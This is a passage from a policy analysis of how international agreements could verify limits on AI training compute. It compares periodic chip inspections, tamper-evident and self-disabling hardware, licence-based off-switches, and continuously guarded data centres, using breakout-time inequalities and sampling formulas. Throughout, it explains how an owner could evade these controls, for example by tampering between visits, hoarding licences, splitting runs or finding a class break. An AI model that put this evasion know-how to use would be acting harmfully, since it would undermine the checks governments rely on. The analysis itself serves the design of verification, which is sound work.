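The closest published calculation is in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where Gan (2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause their AI development. Gan calculates how long one country has to react if the other secretly continues, which is the time the cheat needs to catch up minus the time the other country needs to restart its own programme. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It would at first need twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. But both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

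Gan then adds the cost of monitoring. The less time a country has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter a secret advance, and at some point monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In the example, this happens nearly 19 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth entering.

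Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the model covers progress in AI capability but not safeguards or tampering. But the same problem applies to chip inspections, because an interval that is safe when an agreement is signed may not stay safe. If an owner's stock of 100,000 H100s grew at Gan's rate, it would reach the equivalent of 200,000 within six months, and the longest safe interval would fall from 135 days to 53. An agreement could avoid this by capping the stock as well as inspecting it, or by setting the interval according to the number of chips.

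### Open breakout

In the cases so far, the owner pretends to comply. Shavit calls such an owner a "covert adversary", someone who breaks the rules only if they can still appear to follow them. A state can instead openly expel the inspectors and renounce the agreement.

In that case the inspection interval no longer matters, because everybody knows on the first day. The response starts at once, and the owner still has to free whatever chips are not yet free. If S is the number of days of tampering left to do on the day that the inspectors leave, the breakout fails if:

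L < S + H ÷ (N × a × u)

Each day in S delays the owner by a day and gives everyone else another day to respond. Against open breakout, a safeguard therefore helps if it is slow to remove. A seal that takes a minute to break and can't be repaired is excellent against covert breakout but nearly useless against open breakout, because nobody will inspect it. A well-prepared owner will have done all the untraceable work in advance, so S consists of the work that would have exposed the owner if done earlier.

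In the Grok 4 example with S at zero, the other side has 165 days to stop 100,000 chips and 17 days to stop a million. If the response takes 30 days, a safeguard that delays the use of a million chips by two weeks is just enough. The response lag may differ from the covert case, because nobody has to confirm anything, but the owner now controls the building and has stopped cooperating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes keeping all governed chips in monitored facilities, where the operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. That would make L very short if a company had broken its own country's law and the police could enter the site. It would help much less if the operator answered to the government that had just expelled the inspectors.

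An owner can also combine the two by tampering secretly after one visit and then refusing to let the inspectors in for the next. The covert inequality applies, because the chips have been running since day V and the first outward sign of trouble comes on day I. The inspectors have no broken seals to show, which could lengthen the argument about what to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer from nuclear practice, which is to presume that a party refusing to cooperate has committed a violation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. If governments accepted that rule in advance, a refusal would start the response as surely as a broken seal.

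In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues accept that the host state can always seize hardware on its own territory. They therefore suggest that rivals could put part of their computing in a data centre in a neutral country. A state that left the agreement would lose those chips. If it had a million H100s and kept 800,000 of them abroad, it could use only 200,000 for an open breakout, and the training run would take 83 days instead of 17.

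### Chips that nobody inspects

Neither inequality covers chips that the inspectors don't know about. These chips have no safeguard to tamper with and no scheduled inspection. The only protections left are the length of the training run and the chance of discovery.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about four and a half years for the Grok 4 training run. Ten such sites could do it in 165 days if splitting the training between them didn't reduce efficiency. There could be enough chips for that. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and owners that Epoch could not identify, and it attributes another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds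 of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

### Delay and the cost of frequent checks

In a footnote about nuclear weapons, the Oxford group says that breakout time, the time a state needs to make a weapon, affects how often others must check on it before they will accept an agreement. Harack and colleagues base their wider argument about timing on repeated games, in which two players can each cooperate or cheat in every round. Cooperation lasts longer if each player expects the other to notice cheating and respond quickly, because a cheat then has less time to profit.

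In that argument, stopping a run sooner is always better. The inequality, however, counts stopping a 165-day run on day 160 as a success, just like stopping it on day 5, because it treats an unfinished model as worthless, which it may not be.

Harack and colleagues also separate four moments that can be far apart: when the owner follows or breaks a rule, when the owner hands over a sealed record of what it did, when the verifier checks the record, and when somebody enforces the rule. The verifier generally wants short gaps, because the owner could be breaking the rules in the meantime. The owner may want longer ones, since holding sensitive records in escrow for a while reduces the security risk of sharing them. The inequality limits how much delay the verifier can grant. With 100,000 chips, quarterly inspections and a 30-day response, the chips stop 45 days before the run would finish, so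 the verifier could agree to leave the records sealed for about six more weeks. With 200,000 chips, the verifier could not grant any extra delay.

Harack and colleagues see the amount of work as the biggest difficulty with inspections. There are millions of AI chips, and they consider it infeasible to inspect all of them in detail at short intervals. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least a thousand chips a year. At that rate, checking 100,000 chips every 135 days would take about 270 inspectors, nearly as many as the 280 that the IAEA had for the whole world in 2021. Checking 200,000 chips every 53 days would take almost 1,400.

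Inspectors could reduce the work by checking a random sample large enough that it would very likely include at least one tampered chip. I would then be the time between samples, and safety would be a matter of probability. Harack and colleagues would use inspectors heavily at first, to confirm that a data centre contains the declared hardware and nothing else, and only occasionally after that. In between, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors would watch for tampering without recording what the chips compute. If the sensors worked, I would shrink almost to zero, leaving only the response lag. A 30-day response would then be fast enough to stop up to about 550,000 H100s from completing the Grok 4 run, even if the owner could free them all overnight.

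## The case that tamper-evident chips and periodic inspections are enough

A training run the size of Grok 4 would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than five months. The owner would first have to tamper with all of those chips, and if the tampering left marks, an inspector would need to find only one marked chip before the run ended. On this view, occasional inspections are enough, and a chip doesn't have to withstand tampering by a state's laboratories as long as the tampering leaves visible evidence.

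Shavit set out the most detailed version of this argument. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) supports it with the history of arms control, and Ansari supports it with the economics of attacking chips one at a time. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepts it for some settings. They all argue largely from other fields, since no treaty body has yet inspected AI chips.

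### Which owners the argument covers

CNAS classes the settings in which a safeguard has to work as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, which rules out cases where the owner has expelled the inspectors. It treats tamper-evidence as an intermediate step that chip firms could reach fairly soon, and wants later chips to move towards full tamper-proofing so that inspections matter less.

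Ansari holds safeguards to two standards: defeating them should cost companies and well-funded private groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence. Features already on chips like the H100, such as firmware that runs only with the manufacturer's signature, raise the cost for companies. Private groups are harder to deal with because they operate in countries with lax rules, where inspectors may have no right of entry. Inspectors could find evidence of a state's attack by examining chips, cutting some of them open, or noticing discrepancies in the chip register.

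Ansari also cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors can already count chips and check seals on an ordinary visit, but catching a state that has prepared for the visit probably requires something closer to the highest level.

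### What inspectors would look for

In Shavit's scheme, the firmware saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days on average, and takes a fingerprint of each snapshot. The owner must keep the snapshots and a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and regular checkpoints. When inspectors find a fingerprint on a chip, they ask for the transcript that explains it. To protect the owner's secrets, a computer cluster that both sides trust would repeat short stretches of the training and report only whether the results match.

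Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip. They can visit the data centre, or the owner can send the servers to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. The inspector first confirms that the serial number matches the request, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspector then reads the log and looks for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism.

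Shavit expects a well-resourced owner to be able to defeat the logging, because the owner has unlimited physical access to the chip. The scheme relies on most such attacks damaging the chip in ways that would be "nearly-impossible to hide" from a later inspection. An inspector would therefore be able to detect a violation from either an accurate log or a damaged chip.

Several parts of the scheme are unfinished. Nobody has a provably secure way to check a training transcript, and researchers have shown how to fool the earlier methods Shavit builds on. The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Until that changes, the guarantee covers only chips whose owners have agreed to monitoring.

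### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period. Its inputs are:

- H, the limit on training, in FLOP
- a, the FLOP that one chip performs in a day at full speed
- T, the number of days that the forbidden part of the run lasts
- T_m, the length of the monitoring period in days
- C, the number of chips the owner has
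- f, the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day
- p, the probability of catching the run that inspectors want to achieve

Snapshots from the first H FLOP of a training run aren't evidence of a violation, because the owner was allowed to train that far. The formula therefore covers runs that reach at least 2H, twice the limit. Shavit thinks a smaller overshoot would matter little, because models improve slowly with extra compute. Inspectors who disagree can halve H.

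To do H FLOP in T days, the owner needs at least H ÷ (a × T) chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is that number divided by all the owner's chips:

q = H ÷ (a × T × C)

A chip that took part is evidence only if it has saved a snapshot. Since snapshots come at random, the chance of at least one in a monitoring period is:

w = 1 − e^(−f × T_m)

One inspected chip thus exposes the run with probability q × w, and s chips all fail to expose it with probability (1 − q × w)^s. The run lasts for T ÷ T_m monitoring periods, with a new sample in each, so the chance of missing it every time is (1 − q × w)^(s × T ÷ T_m). Inspectors want that chance to be no more than 1 − p, which gives:

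s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × w)] × (T_m ÷ T)

Shavit applies this to a hypothetical model that takes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and an owner with 100,000 H100s. The run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year, so q is about 0.31 per cent. With one snapshot every ten days and a monitoring period of 30 days, w is 95 per cent, and each inspected chip has a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing the run. Inspectors need to check 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month, for a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

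The caption of Shavit's table gives T as 30 days, but the figures match a run spread over 365 days with a monitoring period of 30 days. A 30-day run would give about 758, so the error hardly affects the result.

The number changes so little because a shorter run needs more chips, which makes each sample more likely to include one of them. Shavit also checked whether an owner could gain by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors then get more rounds of sampling, and the owner's chance of being caught falls by less than 5 per cent even if the run takes a hundred times as long.

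### Catching the run before it ends

The 90 per cent in this example is the cumulative chance over a year. In any one month, the inspectors have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a useful chip. Shavit guarantees detection within one monitoring period after the run ends, but by then the owner has the finished weights and can copy them without leaving a trace.

That may be enough to deter the owner Shavit has in mind, who cheats only if nobody will find out, but it doesn't stop one who wants the model badly enough to accept being caught a month later.

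Shavit's remedy is to set the threshold at a fraction of H and take rolling samples. The number of chips to inspect is inversely proportional to the threshold, so with a threshold of a quarter of the real limit, the inspectors in the example would need to inspect nearly 3,100 chips a year instead of 771, or about 60 a week. They would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot by about the time the run was half done. For a run that takes a year on 314 chips, that leaves up to six months to respond.

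The lower threshold also weakens the evidence. A snapshot from a run that has passed a quarter of the limit isn't proof of a violation, because the owner may intend to stop at half. Inspectors would have to follow every run above the threshold until it ended or passed the limit. Governments could instead lower the legal limit, but that would forbid runs they had been willing to permit.

Continuous sampling fails against an owner who uses all 100,000 chips at once. At full speed, the chips would finish 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. About 11 per cent of them would have saved a snapshot, so that month's sample of 64 would almost certainly include at least one of these, but the inspectors might not see it for weeks. A limit of this size is too low for inspectors to enforce in time against a stock this large. The Grok 4 run, about fifty times larger, would take the same chips 58 days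 even at full speed.

### When the tampering itself leaves a mark

An owner who defeats the safeguard before starting the run gives the inspectors an earlier chance to notice. A broken seal is a violation on the first day, whatever the chip has computed, so the inspectors don't have to wait for a snapshot or for the run to pass H. If the damage is also permanent, the sampling formula becomes much simpler. Baker gives a version of it in which the number of chips to inspect in each round is:

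log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M ÷ N)

M is the number of chips involved in the violation and N is the number from which the inspectors choose. If the owner has tampered with 10 per cent of the stock, the inspectors need to check 22 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, and 44 for a 99 per cent chance. These sample sizes are the same for a stock of 100,000 chips as for a stock of a million.

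An owner could tamper with fewer chips to make the sample less likely to include one, but the run would then take longer. For an owner with a million H100s who wants to train a model like Grok 4, with the chips at 35 per cent of full speed and a 30-day response, the trade-off is as follows:

| Share tampered with | Chips to inspect for a 90 per cent chance | Length of the run | Longest safe interval between samples |
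|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 230 | 4.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 per cent | 22 | 165 days | 135 days |
| 50 per cent | 4 | 33 days | 3 days |
| All | 1 | 17 days | None |

At Shavit's rate of a thousand chips a year, inspecting 230 chips would take one inspector about three months, and the owner would need four and a half years to finish the run. If the owner tampers with every chip, inspecting any one of them will reveal it, but too late for anyone to act. Inspecting more chips doesn't help, because the inspectors need to arrive earlier.

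These numbers assume that inspectors always detect tampering on a chip they inspect. If they noticed it only half the time, they would need to inspect 45 chips instead of 22, and if they noticed it one time in ten, they would need 230, which they could still manage. But the misses may not be independent. If the owner has found a method whose traces the inspectors don't recognise, or can restore the chips before the visit, every chip will look clean however many they inspect.

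The claim that inspectors would recognise damage from tampering is the weakest part of the argument, and the evidence for it is thin. Shavit bases it on general research into hardware attacks and says only that reliable detection "may be possible". He recommends that companies and non-profits practise inspecting chips in working data centres. O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against security standards written for AI hardware, which would at least give inspectors specific requirements to check.

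The inspectors' findings also have to convince other governments. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that states may stop relying on chip monitoring merely because they think somebody could have subverted it. They might then demand access to everything the chips compute. As a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power, which would also end lawful use.

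### Baker's layers of inspection

Baker describes a hypothetical system, built mostly from methods that nuclear inspectors already use, with three layers of defence against tampering at known sites. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, starting soon after the factory makes them. Video cameras monitor the chips in data centres, in storage and in transit. Inspectors can also interview staff and receive tips, which matters because an owner who tampers with thousands of chips needs many people to keep quiet. Baker recommends short notice and random timing for the visits, so that owners have less chance to hide tampering.

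Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips, including checks on chip factories, purchases of data-centre equipment and the rooms of declared data centres. Sampling registered chips gives no information about unregistered ones, so the tampering inspections depend on the register being complete.

Baker's confidence comes partly from the record of nuclear verification. The strongest system in each of three kinds of treaty (non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans) has had no known major failure. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the IAEA's standard agreement. This may be because inspections deter cheating, but it also means they have hardly been tested. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to divert uranium from an inspected reactor, and dropped the plan only because bombing had accidentally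 destroyed other equipment it needed.

The clearest test among Baker's cases is Russia's violation of the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia about five years after the missile's development began. Baker thinks the United States probably discovered the violation before Russia gained a substantial advantage, since the testing programme continued for about two more years. A prohibited training run could finish in less than six months, so an AI treaty would need much faster detection.

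### How much work it would be

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to one prohibited run, and a government could order its companies to do so. Shavit therefore treats all the world's chips as a single stock. He assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. Catching a violation within 30 days of its end, with 90 per cent probability, would require inspecting 232,000 chips a year. At a thousand chips a year per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280.

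The estimate depends heavily on the limit. With a limit the size of Grok 4's training run, the same formula gives about 4,600 chips a year, which five inspectors could handle. Better algorithms add to the work, because governments would have to lower the limit to keep restricting the same capabilities. Faster chips also add to the work.

Baker also considers a far larger stock of 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching somebody who uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. The IAEA verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and again in 2020, and Baker guesses that its inspectors also examine about 140,000 items a year during stocktaking. If each inspected chip put a hundred chips out of use for a day, the lost computing would cost about 0.006 per cent of gross world product, against about 0.002 per cent for nuclear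 inspections. Baker calls all these calculations rough, and several of the assumptions exaggerate the cost for AI.

The number of visits matters more than the number of chips for stopping a run in time. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections in each of those two years, and Baker estimates that there are between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, only some of which hold advanced AI chips. With 1,000 data centres to cover, 2,900 visits a year would allow one to each about every four months. Assuming a 30-day response, that is just often enough for an owner with 100,000 H100s, whose safe interval is 135 days, but far too seldom for one with 200,000, whose safe interval is 53 days. With only 100 data centres, each could be visited every 13 days, which is often enough for owners with up to about 390,000 H100s. Sending sampled chips to a neutral site would save some travel, but the time in transit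 would delay the results.

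## The case that the chip must stop itself

An owner who could remove the controls from a million H100s overnight would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's before a 30-day response ended, even if inspectors saw the first seal break. Some researchers conclude that the chip must stop itself.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, argues that the law's usual approach of penalizing violations after the fact may be useless if a forbidden model has already caused a catastrophe. It calls for a check that nobody can bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Three follow-up reports in 2025, commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, keep the idea but express less confidence in how much a chip can do alone.

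### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the second processor inside the flexHEG enclosure the guarantee processor. It would count FLOP, check the data passing through against whatever rules apply, and use a secret key to sign statements, which could include that a model took fewer than a given number of FLOP to train.

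The enclosure would react to an intrusion in four steps:

1. Sensors constantly measure the enclosure, for example the electrical properties of a fine conducting mesh in its walls. A battery keeps them running when the power is off.
2. If somebody breaches the wall, the readings change and a detection circuit triggers the response. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.
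3. The response erases the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign statements.
4. If the designers have chosen this option, the response also destroys the AI chip, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

The sensors would react within a few milliseconds, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). An alternative without a battery derives the key from the physical characteristics of the enclosure, but it might take seconds, which could be too slow.

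Destroying a chip stops it from computing, but a chip whose keys have been erased may still be able to compute, so somebody has to notice that it has gone silent and shut it down. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal. That would shorten the inspection interval to the time between signals, but the response lag would remain.

Destroying the chip removes both delays, because a chip destroyed when its owner opens it can't be used in the run. If the enclosure destroyed nine of every ten chips, an owner who started with 100,000 H100s would have 10,000 left, and the Grok 4 run would take four and a half years instead of 165 days. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what chips have done, but want automatic disabling where the agreement has to bind an owner who may later break it openly.

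The enclosure would be hard to build. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and for security nobody should open it after sealing, even for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Sensors that triggered by mistake would also destroy good chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent normally and perhaps 5 per cent if regulation demanded it.

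### How a licence runs out

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore reverses the default, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission:

1. The chip generates a long random number, and the owner passes it to the licence issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner can't use the same licence twice.
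3. The chip checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, falls by one with each licensed operation. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

If the data centre had no outside connection, the owner could carry the number and the licence on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such licensing a pause button, because a regulator or treaty body could halt chips already in use by declining to renew their licences. Licences can also expire after a fixed period. In the flexHEG design, owners might have to install new firmware every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip.

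Under inspections, a run fails if the inspection interval I plus the response lag L is shorter than the visible tampering time V plus the length of the run. With a licence that lasts E days, the owner doesn't need to tamper to start a forbidden run, so V drops out. The licence length takes the place of I, and L disappears if the issuer refuses to renew at the first doubt. The condition becomes:

E < H ÷ (N × a × u)

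If the licence instead gives each chip an allowance of A FLOP, the condition is simpler still:

N × A < H

The second version no longer depends on u, the share of full speed that the chips achieve, which inspectors can't know in advance. Both versions hold only as long as nobody defeats the mechanism.

The issuer also needs grounds to refuse a renewal. A bare licence limits the amount of computing but doesn't show what the computing is for, so an issuer who renewed automatically would license the whole forbidden run. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each renewal depend on evidence that past use followed the rules, which the guarantee processor's signed statements could supply.

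An owner might also split a run into pieces that each look lawful, each resuming from the last checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne would counter this by making the chips accept large amounts of outside data only with an auditor's explanation or proof that the data is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, they estimate that reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. But ten runs have only nine waits between them, so the minimum would be 27 months plus the computing time.

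### A seven-day licence for 100,000 chips

An H100 at 35 per cent of full speed performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day. In seven days, 100,000 of them perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 4 per cent of the Grok 4 training run. To finish the run, the owner would need 24 weekly licences in a row from the issuer. Under quarterly inspections with a 30-day response, the same owner would complete nearly three-quarters of it.

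Larger owners get further on one licence:

| Licensed H100s | Share of the Grok 4 run in seven days, at 35 per cent of full speed | The same at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 200,000 | 8 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 500,000 | 21 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 42 per cent | 121 per cent |

So a weekly licence might stop a million chips in time, which no inspection schedule could do with a 30-day response. But the issuer would be relying on the chips running inefficiently. To keep the compute from a single licence below a tenth of the run even at full speed, the licence could last no more than 14 hours. An allowance of 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP per chip would permit the same compute as a seven-day licence at 35 per cent of full speed, and a more efficient owner would only use it up sooner.

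Very short licences are risky for lawful users because a broken connection could stop their work. Petrie recommends that licences last for days, to leave time to restore communications or send the licence some other way.

The benefit shrinks if the issuer hesitates. Suppose it sees something suspicious at the first renewal, on day 7, but keeps renewing while governments spend 30 days deciding what to do. The last licence, signed on day 35, runs until day 42, and by then the owner of 100,000 chips has done a quarter of the run. To prevent this, the agreement would have to bar the issuer in advance from issuing any licence while a question is unresolved.

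Another weakness is that owners could hoard licences. The earlier design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) measures use by counting the chip's clock cycles, and would ideally let a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could then secretly leave chips idle and save up the allowance. After 24 idle weeks, 100,000 chips would have enough for the whole Grok 4 run, so refusing the next licence would not stop it. A secure clock that makes unused licences expire would prevent this, and usage reports might reveal it.

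### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

The 2024 design runs in firmware, so it is the quickest to introduce, but it has a single point of failure. In the 2025 version, Petrie spreads the licence check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own allowance and controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as routing data. If a few blocks stop, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them.

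A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion, and Petrie puts the total at under 1 per cent of the chip's area. The blocks could also use several different designs, some without cryptography, so that one flaw wouldn't compromise the whole chip.

Petrie intended this design mainly to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats a state that attacks openly as the more ambitious case. He analyzed the design but did not manufacture a chip or time an attack.

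### If one defeat works on every chip

A licence does not restrain a chip whose owner has defeated the licence check. If the owner finds a class break, the whole window reopens. The licence length no longer matters, the tampering time falls towards zero, and the window again depends on the inspection interval and response lag. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. They also expect that a state that had openly broken a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and then exploit it across all its chips.

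The security blocks are the main defence, meant to force an attacker to repeat the work thousands of times on every chip. They don't help if someone steals the issuer's signing key, because every block would accept the forged licences. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft would unlock only some of the chips.

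A class break could also do more harm under automatic enforcement than under inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) raises the concern that one state could secretly remove the restrictions on its own chips while its rivals' chips remain restricted. If new rules or licences needed that state's signature, it could refuse to sign and leave its rivals unable to get either.

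They illustrate this with a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening if they race. If p is the chance that the first to cheat wins, cheating pays when:

1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1

That requires p to be above 0.74. If the chips only report what they do, the other power can drop its own limits as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps p fairly close to 0.5. If the chips enforce the rules, the other power first has to find its own way around the enforcement, and p rises. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, if verification works. Enforcement would be better if a breach of a few hours could be decisive, which they don't currently find plausible. The numbers are only illustrative. If winning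 were worth 2, cheating would be the better choice at any p above 0.56.

This is a serious problem for the case, and its own proponents raise it. It matters less for export controls, because a smuggler who unlocks some chips doesn't leave the exporting country's chips locked.

### Who can switch the chips off

Few governments would accept a foreign off-switch in their data centres. Whoever issues the licences could stop research, commercial services and perhaps military systems by letting the licences expire. Losing all the signing keys by accident would disable the chips permanently.

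The designers' main reply is to share control. If a licence from any one of several major powers were enough, no state could switch off another's chips unless all the issuers agreed, but a cheat would need only one friendly issuer to keep the run going. If every power had to sign, a cheat would run out of licences quickly, but each power could also shut down everyone else. For the chips' rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which changes need everybody's signature but a majority can extend the existing rules when talks fail. With three powers, two could still coerce the third.

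A chip could also fall back to a minimum level of service instead of stopping, such as working only in small clusters or running only models the authorities had already approved. That minimum would reassure people only if it were irrevocable, but then nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

Owners may also worry that licence requests could leak secrets. Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per request, enough to concern the owner of an isolated data centre. Licences could come in through one-way data links, but the requests would still have to go out.

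### Chips already in use

A sealed enclosure or an off-switch has no effect on chips that lack it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all the leading designs. Drawing on Epoch AI's figures, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that started at the beginning of 2027 would reach that point between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034.

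Adding the feature to existing hardware might be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update or an added component could be ready in two to four years if it fits easily into existing systems, and a simple tamper-evident enclosure in one to three. The 2024 memo expressed hope for prototypes by the end of 2025, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari still rated flexHEG as needing research.

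The estimate also depends on rapid growth in the stock of Nvidia computing power. That stock has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and old chips would take longer to lose their importance if growth slowed. Chips that are no longer useful at the frontier could also still be used for a prohibited run. A million old H100s would be just as fast in 2034 as they are now. Aarne and Petrie answer that the developers with the most computing will stay ahead and can use their better models for defence, so it is enough to govern the moving frontier. That argument doesn't help a treaty with a fixed FLOP limit. For the old stock, they propose a census, a register, and a recall of some chips to add the feature.

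### Why the designers still want inspections

According to the 2024 memo, flexHEG would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. A year later, Aarne and Petrie called for registries and inspections, and considered location checks a useful addition. They think a system could do without a registry only if every device were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism always blocked violations, and nobody worried about chips that lacked the mechanism. They consider this very unlikely when governments first start relying on the technology.

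Under their plan, inspectors would make random visits to check that the registered owner still has each chip and that nobody has tampered with it. The chips would log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps, since they could work on the chips unobserved during those times. Broken devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. Inspectors would also check data centres and chip factories for unregistered chips, and intelligence agencies would look for secret projects.

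Oversight would begin at the factory, where a compromised batch could defeat the whole scheme before any chip reached its owner. Inspectors would test about one finished device in a thousand, sometimes by imaging the entire chip. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of testing at least one would be 63 per cent. If 10,000 were compromised, about the smallest number useful for a large run, the chance would be over 99.9 per cent, although the testers would still have to recognise the flaw.

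Visits to owners have to cover the case in which the licence has failed, so the original inequality still sets their timing.

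## The case for keeping chips under constant watch

Periodic inspections come too late when an owner has a million chips, and licences fail once somebody has a class break. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would therefore gather the chips in known buildings and keep inspectors, cameras and sensors there permanently to detect tampering within hours.

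MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) because it expects such a system to cause human extinction. The timing argument applies to any limit on training, whether or not one shares that expectation.

In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state hasn't tampered with unguarded hardware. Cankaya therefore puts guards, entry controls and wiring inspections first, and never uses seals and signing keys as the only layer of defence. An owner could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment, but a real attack would have to get past every layer at once, every time.

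Guards are also available now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that most technical ways of checking an AI agreement need years of research, but that inspectors could start counting chips and putting up cameras as soon as governments let them in.

### Gathering the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits.

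Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Smaller clusters above the limit might have to move into a bigger building, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A cluster of 16 H100s could stay outside because it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

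States would register the chips in these clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't write off chips and then use them to practise tampering.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the largest sites within days or weeks, but moving the chips could take longer because the receiving buildings may need more space. They consider a staged schedule that would cover sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, which would give states more time to hide chips.

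They would accept chips in any location if the chips could reliably report on themselves, but they expect the mechanisms for this to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only feasible alternative to gathering them.

### What the watchers would notice

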